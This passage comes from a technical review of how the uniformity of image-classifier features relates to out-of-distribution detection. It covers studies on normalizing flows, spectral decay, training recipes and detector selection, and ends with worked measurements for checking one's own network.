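The simplest remedy, which follows from Lee and colleagues' threshold, is to add some self-supervised loss so that different images of a class keep separate features. Xue and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, the smallest-weight solution for such a mixed loss avoids class collapse. Too large a share of self-supervised loss would make the training resemble unlabelled contrastive learning, which spreads each class widely.

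Harun and colleagues keep the variety in the backbone and let the classes collapse only in the projector. For a batch of N normalised backbone features $\bar z_n$, their penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=-\frac1N\sum_n\log\min_{i\ne n}\|\bar z_n-\bar z_i\|,$$

which falls as each feature moves away from its nearest neighbour. It is a uniformity loss that looks only at the closest pair. With VGG17 it lowered the projector's FPR95 from 67.46% to 65.10%, a small gain for detection. Its larger purpose was to preserve features for transfer.

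Another approach gives each class several centres, often called prototypes, and pulls each image towards the centres that match it best. Suppose a class of dogs contains two breeds whose features lie 60 degrees apart. With a single centre midway between them, training pulls both breeds towards the midpoint, and an unfamiliar animal that lands there looks perfectly typical. With one centre per breed, the same animal is 30 degrees from the nearest centre, while a dog of either breed can lie close to its own breed's centre.

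A k-th neighbour detector can use such subgroups without knowing the centres, so the benefit must come from what training preserves. More centres also cover more of the sphere, which leaves less room between classes. In the HamOS comparison, PALM, the method with several centres per class, had the loosest classes and the worst detection of the five methods, although its 20 epochs of training may be too few for useful subgroups to form.

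## Whether uniformity scores predict detection performance

If a uniformity score predicted how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs, an engineer could choose between networks without collecting any such inputs. No score computed only on familiar inputs can do this for every possible network, because two networks can agree on all familiar inputs and still place unfamiliar ones differently. But the networks people train may be similar enough for a correlation to hold.

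### Eighty ImageNet classifiers

The most direct test comes from Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*. Their detector is a normalizing flow, an invertible network f that learns to map familiar features onto a Gaussian. Because f is invertible, the density of a feature z follows from the Gaussian density q:

$$p(z)=q\big(f(z)\big)\left|\det\frac{\partial f(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

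The determinant corrects for how much f stretches the space. In one dimension, a flow that subtracts 2 and then divides by 0.5 gives a feature at 2 a density of 0.80 and a feature at 3 a density of 0.11. The detector flags inputs whose features have low density.

Cook and colleagues scale the backbone features to length 1 and train the flow for only one epoch. With longer training, the flow fits the familiar data better but detects unfamiliar inputs less well. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, AUROC fell from 96.1% at epoch 0 to 84.4% at epoch 999.

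They then took 80 ImageNet classifiers from PyTorch's public library, measured the uniformity and tolerance of each network's features on familiar inputs, and trained a flow on those features. The unfamiliar data was Textures, a collection of photographs of surfaces.

| Measure of the familiar features | Correlation with AUROC on Textures | Correlation with classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
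| Uniformity (higher means more even) | −0.68 | 0.50 |
| Tolerance | 0.72 | −0.02 |

The reported uniformity score is the negative of the uniformity loss, so the loss itself has a correlation of +0.68 with AUROC. More uniform networks were worse at detecting textures and better at classifying familiar images.

Tolerance alone accounts for about 52% of the variation in AUROC, and uniformity alone for about 46%. If the 80 networks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with AUROC would be 0.59 to 0.81 for tolerance and −0.78 to −0.54 for uniformity. The real uncertainty is larger because networks from one library share designs and training recipes.

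Cook and colleagues explain that compact classes are easier for a flow to fit and leave more low-density space where unfamiliar inputs can land. They suggest that an ideal network would have both high uniformity and high tolerance. This is possible in principle with a thousand classes, because tight, evenly spaced classes then have almost the lowest possible uniformity loss.

The 80 networks faced only one unfamiliar dataset. Two of the library's networks, a ResNet-50 and a small transformer called Swin-T, also faced three others, with these AUROCs:

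| Network | Textures | iNaturalist (nature photographs) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.20% | 81.75% | 78.61% | 72.46% |
| Swin-T | 92.94% | 92.15% | 81.96% | 77.02% |

The ResNet-50 was better on Textures and worse on the other three datasets. A score computed from familiar features alone has one value per network, so it can't rank these two networks correctly on all four. For the ResNet-50, the plain energy score also beat the flow by 8.0 to 11.5 points on the datasets other than Textures. The correlations therefore describe one detector on the kind of data that suits it best.

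### A shared direction behind both numbers

Tolerance and uniformity may both have picked up the same property, a lean of all features towards one direction. For classes of equal size, tolerance is 1 − W, and the variance identity W + B = 1 − ‖m‖² turns this into

$$T=B+\|m\|^2,$$

where B is the between-class variance and m the mean of all features. Tolerance can therefore be high because the class means are far apart or because every feature leans the same way. Suppose two networks both have a tolerance of 0.8. If ‖m‖² is 0.05, B is 0.75 and the within-class variance is about a quarter of that. If ‖m‖² is 0.6, B is only 0.2, and the classes are as wide as the differences between them.

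With a thousand classes, 999 in 1,000 random pairs come from different classes, so the uniformity loss depends mostly on how similar different classes are. If those similarities vary little, the loss at t = 2 is about −4(1 − ‖m‖²), where m is the mean feature vector. When the features lean strongly toward a shared direction, ‖m‖ is larger, which makes them less uniform and also raises tolerance. Cook and colleagues found that lower uniformity and higher tolerance were both associated with better detection.

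How strongly a network's features lean toward a common direction depends partly on its architecture. Random non-negative features like those of a ResNet have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.64, which gives a uniformity loss of about −1.4. Transformer features can take either sign, so they need not lean this way. Cook and colleagues do not list the 80 networks, but the library contains both kinds, so part of the correlation may come from differences between architectures. Measuring that part would require subtracting the mean and repeating the calculation.

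### One network, two scores

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, tested a different summary of the features, the number of directions in which they vary. On each of five familiar datasets, they trained a ResNet-50 with cross-entropy, with SupCon, and with MoCo, which contrasts individual images without labels and keeps a queue of earlier features as negatives. All three networks produced a vector of 128 numbers scaled to length 1, and the contrastive losses acted directly on this vector.

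Their measure is spectral decay. The singular values of the training features record how far the features extend along each of D directions. Scaled to add up to 1, they give shares $s_1,\dots,s_D$, and

$$\rho=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac1D\log\frac{1/D}{s_i}$$

is zero when all shares are equal. With four directions, shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give ρ = 0.05, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43. A low ρ means that the features vary substantially in many directions.

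MoCo had the lowest ρ on every familiar dataset. SupCon had a lower ρ than cross-entropy on all except CIFAR-100. The table shows the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The Mahalanobis score here uses a separate covariance matrix for each class.

| Score and unfamiliar data | Cross-entropy | MoCo | SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, house numbers | 95.0% | 57.4% | 96.2% |
| Kernel density, CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 57.6% | 88.2% |
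| Mahalanobis, house numbers | 89.1% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 78.4% | 90.2% |

On house numbers, switching from kernel density to the Mahalanobis score with the same features raised MoCo's AUROC from 57.4% to 90.8%. With kernel density, MoCo stayed between 31% and 66% on all 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Results this close to guessing would be expected if the features were nearly uniform, since kernel density uses only distances. The Mahalanobis score also uses class labels to find where each class lies and in which directions it varies. Uniformity and spectral decay do not depend on the score, so neither can predict both results.

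Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that features varying in many directions harm kernel density and help the Mahalanobis score. Their results only weakly support the claim about the Mahalanobis score. MoCo had the most varied features on every dataset, but the best Mahalanobis AUROC on only 3 of the 16 pairs. On CIFAR-100, SupCon's features varied in fewer directions than cross-entropy's, but SupCon did better on three of the five unfamiliar datasets.

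They used another measure to explain why MoCo struggles with near inputs. They fitted one Gaussian to each class and one to the whole dataset, then summed the divergences between the whole-dataset Gaussian and each class Gaussian. On CIFAR-10 the sum was 44 for MoCo and 194 for SupCon, so MoCo's classes were much less distinct. A near input shares many general features with the familiar data and can blend in, while a far input may differ even in those general features.

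### Training recipes and detection

The 80 classifiers differed in both architecture and training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) keeps the architecture fixed by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet. Their training recipes include adversarial training (on images altered to fool the network), various kinds of data augmentation, contrastive pretraining, and longer, more elaborate training schedules. The paper tests 21 detectors on eight unfamiliar datasets, grouped as near, far, extreme and synthetic.

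Detection improved with classification accuracy up to the standard network's 76.19% (rank correlation 0.38) and declined slightly above that (−0.08). Over all networks the correlation was 0.04. Most of the networks in the range where detection improved had gone through adversarial training, so the sign of the correlation depends on which training recipes a researcher includes.

Some of the rise follows from how AUROC works. If a share a of familiar inputs is classified correctly, then

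$$\mathrm{AUROC}=a\,A_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

where the two terms on the right compare unfamiliar inputs with correctly and wrongly classified familiar ones. For a detector that uses the largest class probability, Krumpl and colleagues measured 90.72% and 67.70%. With these two values fixed, raising accuracy from 60% to 76% would raise AUROC from 81.5% to 85.2%. For GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers, the values were 89.67% and 89.66%, so accuracy would make no difference.

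The decline also varied by detector. It was pronounced for ReAct and SCALE, which modify large activations, and negligible for GRAM. In an analysis of variance, the group of unfamiliar data accounted for 34.2% of the variation in AUROC. The interaction between network and detector accounted for 21.1%, far more than the network or the detector alone, and this rose to 33.4% when the near datasets were excluded.

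A network's uniformity score gives the same forecast for all 21 detectors, so it can't capture this interaction. A researcher could fit a separate relation for each detector, but that would require detection results for each one, and the relations might change with the recipes in the sample.

Krumpl and colleagues did not correlate uniformity with detection, but they found that strong regularisation compresses the features, sets more of them near zero and makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Such regularisation includes MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. In the 80-classifier test, compact features were associated with better detection. Both findings can hold, because a training recipe may make the familiar classes more compact while leaving unfamiliar inputs far away, or it may bring unfamiliar inputs closer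 too.

### Predicting the detector instead of its performance

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried the more modest task of predicting which detectors will do well on a network, without predicting how well. They used eight measurements of neural collapse, which describe how tightly each class clusters, how evenly the class means and classifier weights are arranged, and how closely the means and weights match.

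Networks with similar measurements also tended to have similar detector rankings, with a correlation of 0.37 to 0.70 depending on the training method. In three of four groups of networks, the best single predictor was how far the angles between the classifier weights departed from those of a simplex. This describes how the classes are arranged but does not measure the spread within them.

Each of their predicted shortlists contained about 8 of 22 detectors and counted as successful if any one of those detectors did well, so part of the gain may come from having about eight chances. Shortlists drawn at random show how large that part is. The table gives the average shortfall from the best available detector in AUGRC, an error measure on which lower is better.

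| Unfamiliar data | Strongest single detector | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Middle | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The random shortlist achieves more than half of the gain in every row. The measurements add some further gain, but an engineer who wants a single detector needs another way to choose among the eight.

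The prediction also failed to carry over to very different networks. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned vision transformers, random shortlists of the same size did about as well as the predicted ones. If eight measurements work only between closely related convolutional networks, a single uniformity score is unlikely to work across architectures.

### Why the correlations disagree

Sohn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.914 between less uniform features and better detection in one-class training, where a higher uniformity score can only mean that the familiar group has spread out. With labelled classes, the score rises both when each class spreads out and when the classes move apart.

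An example with ten classes shows that the uniformity loss does not always distinguish the two. Suppose all pairs of features from the same class have one similarity and all pairs from different classes have another. The last two columns give the angles from a class centre to a typical member of that class and to a point midway between two centres, where an unfamiliar input might land.

| Network | Similarity within a class | Similarity between classes | Uniformity loss | Centre to class member | Centre to midpoint |
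|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.20 | −2.51 | 27° | 38° |
| Looser classes | 0.65 | 0.20 | −2.79 | 36° | 36° |
| Separated classes | 0.80 | 0.00 | −2.79 | 27° | 45° |

The last two networks have the same uniformity loss, but a distance score can't distinguish the midpoint from a typical class member in the one with looser classes. In the one with separated classes, the midpoint is 18 degrees further out. Uniformity will therefore appear to harm detection if the networks in a study differ mainly in looseness, and to help if they differ mainly in separation.

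The number of classes changes which property the uniformity loss is sensitive to. With a thousand classes and the same similarities, the three losses are −3.19, −3.20 and −3.98, so the loss depends on how separated the classes are and barely on how loose they are. Correlations from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet therefore involve different properties even when the formula is the same.

The layer also matters. Keshtmand and colleagues scored the features the contrastive loss acted on. Cook and colleagues used backbone features of trained classifiers, where uniformity is a by-product of learning to classify, since the usual cross-entropy loss has no term that encourages it.

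Studies also disagree because they sample different ranges of networks. Wang and Liu found that classification accuracy peaked at a moderate uniformity, and Sohn and colleagues found the same for detection when they varied the batch size. If the relation has a peak, the correlation is positive in a sample from one side of it, negative in a sample from the other, and may be near zero in a sample from both. Accuracy and detection behaved like this in the 56 ResNet-50 networks.

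A training recipe can also affect both uniformity and detection performance. If newer recipes made features more uniform and, through some other change, made unfamiliar inputs harder to flag, the two would be correlated, but making a network's features less uniform would not improve detection. Experiments that change one thing during training are better evidence of whether uniformity itself affects detection. In Yousef and colleagues' work, for example, an added normalisation step kept one-class features concentrated and also improved detection, although the step may have had other effects.

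### Measurements for one's own network

A few separate measurements are more informative than one uniformity score. They should come from the layer that the detector uses, and from familiar images that the network did not train on, because training images tend to form tighter classes than new ones.

In a small made-up example for checking the calculations, the features lie on a circle. Class A has features at −20° and 20°, and class B has features at 70° and 110°. The feature of an altered copy of each image lies 10° from that of the original. Two unfamiliar inputs have features at 45° and 200°.

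| Measurement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment loss (α = 2) | Mean squared distance between an image and its altered copy | 0.03 |
| Uniformity loss (t = 2) | Log of the mean Gaussian potential over pairs of different images | −1.73 |
| Within-class variance W | 1 minus the mean squared length of the class means | 0.12 |
| Between-class variance B | Mean squared length of the class means minus the squared length of the overall mean | 0.44 |
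| Shared lean | Squared length of the overall mean | 0.44 |
| Angle to the nearest centre | Computed for each input separately | Familiar: 20°. Unfamiliar: 45° and 110° |

W, B and the shared lean should always add up to 1, which is a quick test for errors.

The alignment loss measures how much the chosen alterations change an image's features. It should be compared with the mean squared distance between unrelated images, here 1.49, because features that all point in similar directions are close together whether or not their images match. The loss can't show whether the network is also insensitive to the property that will distinguish unfamiliar inputs. An engineer who expects those inputs to have odd colours can test this by recolouring familiar images and measuring how far their features move. If the positive pairs are members of the same class, the alignment loss equals 2W and adds no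 information beyond W.

The overall uniformity loss is most useful for comparing networks with the same architecture, training data and number of classes. In one-class training, a density score may fail if the loss is close to its theoretical minimum. With labelled classes, the loss doesn't distinguish spread within classes from spread between them.

W measures the spread within classes and B measures the spread between them, so the ratio W/B shows how wide the classes are relative to the differences between them. Small samples make W too low. With n images per class, its expected value is 1 − 1/n times the true value, so five images per class lower it by 20% on average. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects this, and in the example it raises W from 0.12 to 0.23.

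Both numbers are averages, so one loose class or one crowded pair of centres can go unnoticed. Listing W for each class and the smallest angle between any two centres will reveal them. Neither number measures where unfamiliar inputs land.

The angle to the nearest centre is the only measurement in the table that uses unfamiliar inputs. Its average is less useful than the overlap between the angles of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If 95% of familiar images lie within 40 degrees of their nearest centre, the share of unfamiliar images within 40 degrees is the FPR95 of a detector that uses this angle as its score. That share is therefore a detection result for the datasets tested, and it predicts performance on other data only if that data lies in similar places on the hypersphere.

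The angle can also mislead when a class has several subgroups, so a k-th neighbour score on the same features is a good check. It also helps to count how many unfamiliar images are nearest to each class centre. Keshtmand and colleagues found that classifiers tended to assign unfamiliar images to the classes whose features most resembled the dataset as a whole, so a few classes may account for most of the errors.

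The test should include near inputs as well as far ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sort unfamiliar datasets by a set of CLIP distances that includes the angle to the nearest class centre. Using all of these distances, they place house numbers at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 and far from TinyImageNet. They caution that CLIP may be less reliable for fine distinctions, such as telling aircraft variants apart or spotting a scratch on a known part, and that its distances need not match the errors of a particular classifier.
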